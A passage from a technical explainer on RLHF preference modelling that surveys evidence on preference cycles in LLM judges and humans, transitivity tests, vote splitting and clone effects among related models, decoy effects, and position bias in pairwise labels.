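Comparing the held-out losses of different models is more informative. If a larger reward network has a reliably lower loss, the smaller one did not capture the true probabilities, either because its class could not represent them or because training did not find them. If a model that reads both responses together does better still, the preferences could be cyclic, or the model may make better use of the text. Equal losses don't establish realizability, because both models may lack the same feature. Several labels on the same pair give a better standard, because they allow an estimate of how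 much of the loss is random variation.

Calibration is a weaker test. A model is calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts a 70% chance that annotators choose the first response, they choose it 70% of the time. In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, the constant reward predicts 50% for every pair. If the order within each pair is random, annotators choose the first response half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated although it is wrong about every pair. Poor calibration shows that the probabilities are wrong, but the cause could be overfitting or a wrong link rather than a restricted reward class.

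Held-out labels also cover only the kinds of pairs chosen for training, so they can miss errors on other pairs. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a policy trained only on comparisons of A with C predicts new comparisons of A with C perfectly, yet it ranks the best response, B, last. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) raises the related concern that, when a policy class only approximately contains the best policy, training selects the policy that fits preferences best, which may not be the one closest to the best policy. The paper leaves guarantees for that case to future work.

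## How often preferences run in cycles

Average held-out loss can't show whether a reward model's errors come from cycles, so several research groups have counted cycles directly. They collect a verdict on every pair among three items and check whether the verdicts form a cycle. Most of these counts use LLM judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. Studies of people are older and mostly concern other kinds of choices, and little can be inferred about people's cycle rate from that of LLM judges, or vice versa.

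### What a cycle rate can show

Three labels, one for each pair, can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles. An annotator who flips a coin for every pair therefore produces a cycle 25% of the time. In general, if the labels are independent and p_AB is the probability of choosing A over B, the chance of a cycle is

$$p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA}+p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC}.$$

| True preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C | Chance that three single labels form a cycle |
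|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Bradley–Terry scores 1 point apart | 73% | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| Bradley–Terry scores 2 points apart | 88% | 88% | 98% | 2.8% |
| An order, but no scores | 80% | 80% | 60% | 28% |
| A weak cycle | 51% | 51% | 49% | 25% |
| A strong cycle | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |

A strong cycle in the population raises the rate of cyclic labels only from 25% to 33%, and preferences with a clear order can produce more cyclic labels than a weak cycle does. Under Bradley–Terry the rate never exceeds 25%, but any lower rate is consistent with some set of scores. A raw rate therefore needs to be compared with a null model. The natural way to build one is to fit Bradley–Terry scores to the data, simulate new labels for the same pairs from those scores, and count the cycles in the simulated labels.

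The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under Bradley–Terry, the product rule makes the two terms in the formula equal, so a triple is as likely to cycle one way as the other. In the strong cycle, one direction is eight times as common as the other. Detecting such an imbalance requires several labels on each of the three pairs. An imbalance shows only that the product rule fails, which can also happen when the preferences follow a consistent order.

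As with the voting panels earlier, taking the majority of many labels per pair removes most chance cycles. If the responses are equally good, however, the cycle rate stays at 25%.

### A test for a consistent order

Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that majority preferences form a ranking. Tests of it usually assume that it holds and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset will nearly always pass. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead uses the null hypothesis that the condition fails, so rejecting the null is evidence for a ranking.

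For three responses with n labels on each pair, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the observed shares of labels for A over B, B over C, and C over A. In a cycle, all three shares lie on the same side of one half. The test statistic adds up the evidence on each side and takes the smaller total:

$$T=\min\Big(\sum_{r_l<1/2}2n\,\mathrm{KL}\big(r_l\,\|\,\tfrac12\big),\;\sum_{r_l>1/2}2n\,\mathrm{KL}\big(r_l\,\|\,\tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

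If the observed majorities form a cycle, one of the sums is empty and T is zero. The test accepts an order at the 5% level when T exceeds about 4.23. With more than three responses, T is the smallest value over all triples. Toyoda proves that the same threshold works for any number of responses, because every triple has to pass.

The test needs a lot of data. If 60% of labels favor A over B, 60% favor B over C, and 60% favor A over C, T passes the threshold only with more than 105 labels on each pair. With majorities of 55%, it takes more than 420. Toyoda evaluates the test in simulations with up to 15 items and 900 labels per pair, where it wrongly accepts an order about 5% of the time in the hardest case. An earlier procedure exceeded its error limit in that case because its guarantee does not cover exact ties. The 2026 paper reports no findings on real preferences. The test also requires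 the same number of labels on every pair, which RLHF datasets rarely have.

### The AlpacaEval study

The best-known count of preference cycles in LLM judges comes from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). The paper used answers from 20 language models to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, OpenAI models from 2023 that are now several generations old. Xu and colleagues calculated a win probability for each pair of answers from the judge's token probabilities, querying each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

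The study's headline rates of non-transitivity are 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but most of these cases are not cycles. The study treats an averaged win probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counts any pattern that no ranking with ties could produce, such as A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C. Of the 27 combinations of win, loss and tie, 14 count as non-transitive, and only two of those are cycles. An appendix repeats the count without treating that range as a tie.

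| Quality gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

When ties are excluded, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, produces cycles hardly more often than the stronger one. Its high rates with ties included arise because its verdicts depend heavily on which answer comes first. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts flipped when the order changed. Averaging two opposite verdicts gives a probability near 50%, which the study records as a tie.

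A low rate of cycles doesn't prove good judgment, either. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, and Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo's remaining verdicts follow fixed biases such as this.

Most of GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases also involve sensitivity to the order in which answers are shown. In the triple with the smallest quality gaps, 68 instructions counted as non-transitive, and on 67 of them at least one verdict flipped when the order changed. Non-transitivity occurred on 11% of the instructions with a flipped verdict and 0.5% of the rest. This doesn't prove that order sensitivity caused the non-transitivity, since a judge is also more likely to flip when two answers are about equally good. Balancing the order reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, compared with showing each pair in one random order.

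The cycle rate also depends on the judge's prompt. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering, its verdicts depended less on the order of the responses, but the number of instructions with cycles, counted without the tie band, rose from 23 to 47.

Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts produced no cycle among the 20 models, which form 1,140 triples. A cycle did appear when the researchers used a single verdict per pair in random order. The balanced averages still violated the product rule slightly. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Averaging over instructions, like pooling annotators, can cause such a gap even if the judge follows Bradley–Terry on each instruction.

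Xu and colleagues nevertheless fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all pairs and found that its ranking matched human votes on Chatbot Arena better than the ranking from AlpacaEval's usual method, which compares every model with a single baseline. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

### Newer judges

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to complex questions. The share of triples that formed cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper doesn't compare these rates with a null model or report the number of triples. A judge that followed Bradley–Terry exactly would produce 15.3% if the answers were about 0.8 points apart, and 4.7% if they were about 1.7 points apart. All three judges could therefore follow Bradley–Terry, with GPT-4o separating the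 answers more sharply than the other two.

Cycles look much more common when researchers count the prompts that have at least one cycle instead of the triples that are cycles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one.

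Gupta and Kumar conclude that the average hides widespread inconsistency. But eight summaries form 56 triples, so even rare cycles will affect many documents. Qwen's rate for coherence was 2.2% of triples. If triples were independent, 71% of documents would contain a cycle at that rate, and the actual share was 50%. A single reversed preference can also create a cycle. If a judge follows a perfect ranking except that it prefers the third summary to the first, the document has one cycle. If it instead prefers the last of the eight to the first, the document has six.

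Mistral's coherence verdicts were much worse on one document, where they formed cycles in 17 of 56 triples (30.4%). Coin flips would give 14 on average, so the judge was no more consistent than chance on that document. The maximum possible for eight items is 20.

Gupta and Kumar do not report swapping the order of the summaries. If a given pair of systems always appeared in the same order, a judge that favored the first position could look perfectly transitive regardless of the summaries' content. They also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles. This improved agreement with human rankings for one judge, worsened it for another and changed nothing for the other two, so the cycles seem to be scattered errors that ordinary averaging already handles.

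*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses that belong to any non-transitive group, counting a verdict as a tie if it flips when the two responses swap order. A single verdict can put many responses in such a group. If a judge ranks ten responses perfectly but prefers the last to the first, all ten belong to one non-transitive group, so the share is 100%, though only 6.7% of the triples are cycles. Yu and colleagues also removed the verdicts behind such groups from a judge's training data and retrained it. The judge's share fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with human labels rose by only 0.6%.

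### Fewer cycles than Bradley–Terry predicts

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, compared how often language models' preferences formed cycles with the rate expected under a fitted Bradley–Terry model. They asked eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two films they preferred. Each made 20,000 choices among 200 films. They then counted cycles in every triple of films whose three pairs had all come up, and simulated the same comparisons from the fitted scores to get the expected rate.

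The models produced cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of triples. The Bradley–Terry simulations produced more, from 16.1% to 19.9%. Much of the sampling paired films with similar scores, which are the most likely to form cycles, so the low rates aren't due to choosing easy pairs.

Bradley–Terry is wrong here too, but in the opposite direction from what critics of a single reward expect. It treats each answer as an independent random draw. When Jee and Shaw repeated a comparison ten times at temperature 0, a setting that removes most randomness, the models gave their most common answer 96% to 100% of the time. If a model picks the lower-scored option every time, that choice is not random noise, and a set of such choices can contain few cycles. The fitted scores still predicted 69% to 83% of held-out choices, which Jee and Shaw estimate to be 82% to 90% of the best possible accuracy.

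This result supports the argument for using a single reward to rank responses, because the order is more reliable than one would expect from the fitted probabilities. But choosing between film titles differs from comparing two long answers, and a language model may have learned a fairly settled ranking of famous films from published lists.

### One ordering or several

A judge's choices might run in cycles because they mix several rankings that are each consistent, as with the three annotators in the earlier example. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests this idea within single language models. Seven open-weight models compared every pair within each of four 50-item sets, in both orders and with four wordings. Two tasks had correct answers (which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life). The other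 two were choosing the funnier joke and choosing which person a runaway car should hit, a dilemma from the Moral Machine experiment.

Their first test concerns strong stochastic transitivity, which fails when A is preferred to B and B to C, but the preference for A over C is weaker than at least one of those preferences. They measured the average size of these failures and compared it with simulations in which each item has one score and any increasing function can convert score gaps to probabilities. The measured failures were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, and the difference was significant for every model and task when they held the wording and order fixed.

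The test used by Chawla and colleagues supports the claim that no single set of scores with one link explains the choices. They conclude more broadly that no single ordering does. But choices can fail strong transitivity and still follow one order, as when A is preferred to B 80% of the time, B to C 80%, and A to C only 60%. Some of their examples are real cycles, though. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

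They then fit a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_k \pi_k\Big[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big)\Big].$$

Here π_k is the weight of ordering k, r_k its scores, and α_k the chance of a random answer. To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues held out all comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture clearly beat a single Bradley–Terry model on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, but did little or no better on jokes and city populations.

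The estimated number of orderings ranged from 1.00, in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, to 4.89, close to the limit of five. The first test also found violations in those eight cases, which a mixture with only one ordering can't explain. Where the mixture does fit better, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from random errors correlated across items.

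On factual questions, extra orderings reflect mistakes rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Triples that included Denver broke strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% overall. A developer who found cycles in an LLM judge's labels would want to correct errors like this one rather than train a Nash policy on labels that contain them.

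### Cycles in human choices

The classic human evidence comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Students chose between gambles whose prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in four equal steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The odds of neighboring gambles looked almost the same, and some students usually chose the one with the larger prize. When they compared the first gamble with the last, they chose the one with better odds, which completes a cycle. Tversky ran the main experiment with eight students whom he had selected from 18 because they tended to choose this way, so it shows that cycles can occur but not how common they are.

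Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argue that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences, because a person might have a consistent ranking on every trial but not always the same one. This explanation makes a testable prediction. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for every mixture of rankings,

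$$p_{AB}+p_{BC}+p_{CA}\le 2 .$$

They found that the data from many of the studies were consistent with such mixtures.

The same inequality applies to a group of annotators and helps separate two of the views about RLHF. The proportions in the cycle of two-thirds majorities add up to exactly 2, so consistent people who disagree with each other can produce it. Those in the earlier cycle of 90%, 60% and 60% add up to 2.1, which no population of consistent annotators could produce, even if each person's choices are noisy and follow Bradley–Terry. A single reward can't fit either cycle, and giving each annotator a separate reward can fit only the cycle of two-thirds majorities.

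Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas and found three orderings. One, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors protecting doctors and executives, and the third has the remaining 15%. Disagreement on this scale is a problem for a pooled reward, but it need not cause cycles, because when more than half of people share a ranking, every majority vote follows it.

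### Human labels of model responses

These human studies concern gambles and moral dilemmas rather than language model responses. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers but tested only the LLM judges for cycles. More than 95% of the human preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than another and still has a higher vote score. These preferences can't form a cycle because the preferred answer always has the higher score.

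Other common datasets can't show cycles either, because they have one pair or one ranking per prompt. On Chatbot Arena, users typically write their own prompts and vote on two answers, so there is no third answer to compare. Combining different people's rankings of the same responses could reveal a cycle in majority preferences, but only if many people ranked each set.

A suitable dataset would use prompts from real RLHF training, with at least three responses to each from the model being trained. Annotators would judge every pair separately and in random order, to keep them from deriving their answers from a ranking. With 110 labels per pair, Toyoda's test could confirm an order with 60% majorities. For 1,000 prompts with three responses each, that would take 330,000 labels, about a fifth of Chatbot Arena's 1.7 million votes.

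Some annotators should also judge all three pairs of a triple several times, weeks apart, and the dataset should record who gave each label. If most prompts passed the test for an order, there would be a strong case for using a single reward to rank responses. If majority preferences formed cycles but each person's were consistent, that would suggest pooling caused the cycles. If individuals had stable cycles, or if the three shares often added up to clearly more than 2, separate rewards would not help, and there would be human evidence for modeling pairs directly, which is currently missing.

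## Whether choices depend on similar or additional options

Preferences can violate Bradley–Terry without forming a cycle. A person's choice between two responses may depend on how similar they are, or on what else the person could have chosen. The second case violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that other options don't change the odds of choosing one of the two responses over the other.

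### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, so the car and the bus have equal scores. The town then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If all three options have equal scores, each gets a third of the commuters, so a third of the drivers switch to a bus even though the new one differs from the old one only in color. More plausibly, half the commuters still drive and the two buses share the rest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traces the example to Gerard Debreu, who made the same point in 1960 with two recordings of one piece of music.

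The buses show near-copies splitting votes. Adding a copy of B takes votes mostly from B, so the odds of A over B rise.

A decoy has the opposite effect. If a new option is clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A, B may look better by comparison and gain votes.

Similarity can also matter when there are only two options, because people may choose more consistently between near-copies. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 98% of people choose Pepsi over Coke, but Pepsi and Coke each split evenly with 7-Up. From those even splits, the product rule would predict an even split between Pepsi and Coke. People who want a cola agree on which is better, but people differ on whether they prefer cola or lemon-lime.

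Pairwise labels alone cannot reveal a decoy effect or vote splitting because the annotator never sees a third option. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a related limit for the probit model, a version of Thurstone's model in which the random errors in different options' scores can be correlated. Pairwise choices cannot determine these correlations, so the paper uses best-of-three choices. For example, if A, B and C have equal average scores, people choose each option in any pair half the time, whatever the correlations are. But when people choose among all three, C wins a third of the time if the errors are independent and equally large, and almost half the time if A and B have nearly the same error.

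### Related models on Chatbot Arena

Pairwise votes can still show whether people tell near-copies apart more sharply, if researchers decide in advance which options count as near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues did this with 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labeled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

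$$\log\frac{P(i\succ j)}{P(j\succ i)}=k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j),$$

where s_i is the score of model i and k_ij is a multiplier for that kind of pair. It is 1 for unrelated pairs, and under Bradley–Terry it would be 1 for every pair.

The multipliers were 1.37 for versions (95% interval 1.20–1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14–1.34) and 1.12 for models from the same lab (1.01–1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

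One explanation is that related models share strengths and weaknesses, which cancel out when people compare them directly. In Thurstone's model, if the errors in two models' scores have correlation ρ and those of unrelated models have correlation ρ₀, the multiplier is

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}} .$$

With ρ₀ = 0, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

In both datasets that Bakshi and colleagues examined, similar wording and formatting predicted the effect better than similar meaning. In the newer dataset, family labels added little to the prediction once similarity of wording was included. These are correlations, and Arena votes can't separate the effect of similarity within one comparison from differences in how much voters value features that related models share.

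The main analysis drops ties, which voters called in 44% of comparisons between versions and 35% of those between unrelated models. Including ties considerably reduces the multiplier for versions.

| Pair of models | 2024, ties dropped | 2024, ties modeled separately | 2024, ties as half wins | 2025, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
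| Same lab | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The last column comes from a smaller replication with 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. The three multipliers in it jointly differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004). But when Bakshi and colleagues required at least 50 decisive votes per pair, as in the main analysis, the interval for each multiplier reached or nearly reached 1.

Timing doesn't seem to explain the result. Arena collects many votes on a model just after its launch, often against its predecessor, so the result might reflect changes in the models or voters. Giving each model a separate score for every week left the multiplier for versions at 1.36. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

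### What a correction gains

The leaderboard barely changes when the fit accounts for model families. The new ranking has a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the original, no model moves more than three places, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swap order. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the scores.

The error matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. On held-out votes from the 2024 data, plain Bradley–Terry put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero. The correction, which adds four to six parameters, roughly halved this error. It also reduced the overall loss on held-out votes, but only by about 0.1%, and almost all of that came from modeling ties. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated the correction on 2024 data and applied it unchanged to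 the 2025 models, they couldn't establish that it predicted the winner any better. A lab can avoid the problem by collecting direct votes between the two versions. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 points.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested a general preference model, which can represent cycles among the language models. It used four extra parameters per language model, about 500 in total. On new votes, it and the other flexible preference models improved the loss by at most about 0.02%, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models missing from the training data. This is evidence that cycles matter little in Arena's overall win rates. But we can infer little from it about cycles among responses to a single prompt, because those could cancel out when Arena combines votes on many prompts.

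That limit also applies to the main finding. Arena scores whole language models across prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. RLHF often compares two responses from the same model, which are near-copies in some respects, so the reward gaps could have a similar error. Changing β would correct the error if it multiplied every training pair's gap by the same factor, but not if the factor differed between pairs from one model and pairs from two unrelated models.

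Bakshi and colleagues looked for this in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, which OpenAI researchers had collected for a 2020 paper, but they call their test inconclusive. Pairs of summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17 relative to pairs with one human and one model summary. But the multiplier was only 1.02 in the training portion of the data, with an interval that included 1. Pairs with more similar meanings also had lower rather than higher multipliers.

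### Adding a third answer

Bakshi and colleagues used LLM judges to test for vote splitting because they needed choices among three answers. Eight language models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four judges from different labs made 138,400 choices between two or three anonymous answers. In each three-way test, the judge chose among answers from a model S, an unrelated model T, and a third model, which was either a relative of S or an unrelated model about as strong as that relative.

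If irrelevant alternatives don't matter, the odds of T over S should be the same whether or not the third answer comes from S's relative. They were about 11% higher when it did (a log-odds shift of 0.10, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.16), as expected if the relative took votes mostly from S. With three equally popular options, an exact copy of S would double the odds, a log-odds shift of 0.69, so the observed shift is about one-seventh as large.

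Some of this shift may come from averaging over prompts. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so the overall odds could shift even if the judges satisfied independence on every prompt. Comparing odds within prompts reduced the average shift to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

Human data give only limited support. In PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated up to four answers to their own prompts, the ratings of related models were more correlated than those of unrelated models. But participants' choices showed clear vote splitting for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1.

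### When larger menus reverse a reward

Vote splitting can lead a reward model to favor what most people dislike. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three messages that guess a person's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" get equal scores. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it should get the same score, and the standard model then predicts that each message gets a third of the votes. In reality, half the people would still choose "dog", and the other half would be divided between "cat" and "feline".

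Suppose 60% of people like cats and 40% like dogs, and annotators choose the best of all three messages. "Cat" and "feline" get 30% each and "dog" gets 40%, so the fitted reward ranks "dog" first. Pairwise labels avoid this because "cat" beats "dog" 60% to 40%. The table shows how the label format affects the fit, assuming people order "cat" and "feline" at random.

| Labels | Score of "cat" minus score of "dog" |
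|---|---|
| Choices between two messages | +0.41 |
| Best of three | −0.29 |
| Best of three, split into pairs of the winner and each loser | −0.29 |
| Full rankings, split into all pairs | +0.41 |
| Full rankings, fitted with Plackett–Luce | +0.69 |

Xu, Dong and colleagues suggest that splitting each choice into pairs might be more robust, but here it changes nothing, because "cat" still wins only 30% of the time and "dog" 40%. Full rankings help because cat lovers also rank the cat message they didn't choose above "dog".

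More generally, let p be the share of people who like the more popular kind of response, ζ the starting model's probability of producing that kind, and m ≥ 3 the number of responses on each menu. Xu, Dong and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and people who care only about the kind of response, standard RLHF and DPO end up producing only the less popular kind if

$$p<\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{m}}{1-\zeta^{m}-(1-\zeta)^{m}} .$$

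The right side is the average share of the popular kind on menus that contain both kinds. If ζ is 80%, this share is 60% for menus of three responses and 66% for menus of four. A model that already tends to produce what most people like is therefore more likely to learn the opposite. For pairs, the right side is always one-half, so the model learns the majority's preference.

They also demonstrated the reversal with a reward model based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. The only prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" When each comparison had one answer from GPT-3.5, usually concise, and one from GPT-4, usually more informative, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each menu had one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell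 below 50%. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but divided those choices among three similar answers. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in a neural reward model, though the unbalanced menus made it likely.

Some other training methods fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning treats the log of a response's probability as its reward, so that a policy will reflect the range of people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and there are ten equally good ways to phrase the first idea and 100 ways to phrase the second. The method makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second, but because the second has more phrasings, the policy expresses the first idea only 13% of the time. Xu, Dong and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, which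 have more possible phrasings. They prove that SLiC, which also trains directly on response probabilities, has the same problem. DPO avoids it with pairwise labels because its reward measures a response's probability relative to its probability under the starting model.

### Duplicates in the training pairs

Near-copies of a response can also distort an ordinary pairwise reward model when they appear in different comparisons. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, each copy gives comparisons against that response more weight in the Borda scores. This can change the ranking if pooled preferences violate Bradley–Terry.

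Suppose 35% of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, 25% rank them A > C > B, and 40% rank them B > C > A. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 57.5%, so A ranks first. Adding an exact copy of C, the worst response, leaves A at 60% but raises B to 63.3%, because B beats C more often than A does. B now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large scores, is not robust to approximate clones. A fit is robust in this sense if adding a response very similar to an existing one changes the learned reward only slightly. They propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset and more to unusual ones. In the example, giving the two copies of C half weight each puts A back in first place. They prove that the weighted fit is robust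 when the win rates in the data match those in the population.

They also tested the method on language models' answers to one prompt, with other language models as annotators. Adding near-copies of answers changed the standard reward much more than the weighted one. Developers could use this method with existing pairwise labels, but they would need a reliable measure of similarity. The proof assumes that responses with similar features have similar rewards for every annotator. A correct answer and a copy with one wrong digit may violate this assumption by having almost the same embedding but very different value.

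### Decoys

In the standard decoy experiment, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced in 1982, some people choose between two products, such as a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. Others also see a decoy, such as a $400 phone with a rating of 50, which is worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality but has a higher rating than the $130 phone. There is a decoy effect if a larger share of people choose the $350 phone when the decoy is present.

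In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment on language models, with phones, frying pans, cars and real estate. They measured how much the target product's share of choices increased when a decoy was added. For GPT-4, the increase was 0.38 when the target was the more expensive product, but only 0.05 (not statistically significant) when it was the cheaper one.

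Other models gave mixed results. Google's Flan-T5 scored 0.20 with the cheaper target and −0.18 with the more expensive one. Without a decoy, it already chose the expensive product almost every time, so adding one could only reduce how often it chose that product. The original GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, whatever the product. These scores are mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and choosing a phone by price and rating differs from judging an answer.

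To test whether a decoy changes how annotators choose between two model responses, researchers would add a third that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other. For example, annotators could choose between a short answer and a detailed one, with or without a third answer that repeats the detailed one but adds a factual error. Bakshi and colleagues call one of their PRISM analyses a decoy test, but it measures vote splitting because it adds answers from related models rather than clearly worse answers.

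### Models with context effects, and their cost

The nested logit model allows for vote splitting by putting similar options in a group, or nest. Suppose S₁ and S₂ share a nest and T is on its own. With scores s₁, s₂ and t, the probability of choosing T is

$$P(T)=\frac{e^{t}}{e^{t}+\big(e^{s_1/\lambda}+e^{s_2/\lambda}\big)^{\lambda}},\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1 .$$

At λ = 1, this is the ordinary formula. As λ approaches 0, S₁ and S₂ act as a single option. In a direct choice between S₁ and S₂, the model multiplies their score gap by 1/λ, so λ controls both vote splitting and how sharply people tell the two apart. Arena's multiplier of 1.37 for versions corresponds to λ = 0.73. With this value and three equal scores, T gets 38% of three-way choices, compared with 33% under the ordinary formula.

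Nested logit requires few extra parameters. The Arena correction uses one value of λ for each of its three kinds of related models, plus three parameters for ties. But developers must decide which responses belong together, and the model did not fit the LLM judges' choices well. For three of the four judges, the values of λ estimated from pairs predicted three-way choices worse than λ = 1 did. Nested logit also cannot represent a decoy that raises another option's share, because adding an option to the model never increases the share of an existing one.

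Zhang and colleagues use a more general model in which an option's score depends on the other options in the set S:

$$u_j(S)=v_j+\sum_{k\in S\setminus\{j\}}v_j(k)+\sum_{\{k,l\}\subseteq S\setminus\{j\}}v_j(k,l)+\dots$$

Here v_j is option j's own score, and v_j(k) is the change in that score when option k is present. v_j(k) is positive if k is a decoy that helps j, and negative if k is similar to j and reduces how often j is chosen. The terms for two other options can represent a compromise effect, in which a middle option gains when there is an extreme option on each side.

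With n possible options, the full model has n·2^(n−1) terms, or about 10.5 million for 20 options. Keeping only the effects of single options reduces this to n², or 400. DeepHalo uses a neural network to compute the effects from the options' features, so the number of parameters need not grow with the number of options. The network's depth limits how many options can interact.

On a test set of human choices between ways to travel to the shops, DeepHalo's log-loss was 1.53, compared with 1.57 for a model with only single-option effects and 1.73 for one with fixed scores. Including effects that involve more than two other options barely improved the fit to the training data. These results don't cover judgments of text. Using such a model in RLHF would require labels from menus of at least three responses. A response's score would also change with the menu, so developers would have to decide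 which score the policy should maximize.

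## Whether choices depend on order, anchors and wording

The Bradley–Terry model gives each pair of responses a single preference probability, regardless of how the pair is presented. But annotators can label the same pair differently when the responses swap places on the screen, when the instructions change, or when they have just seen something that sets a different standard. Some of these effects average out as developers collect more labels. Others favor one response no matter how many labels they collect, and some make it unclear what the labels should measure.

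### Position as a term in the log-odds

The simplest model of order adds a constant b in favor of the first response:

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\begin{cases} r(A)-r(B)+b & \text{if } A \text{ comes first}\\ r(A)-r(B)-b & \text{if } B \text{ comes first.}\end{cases}$$

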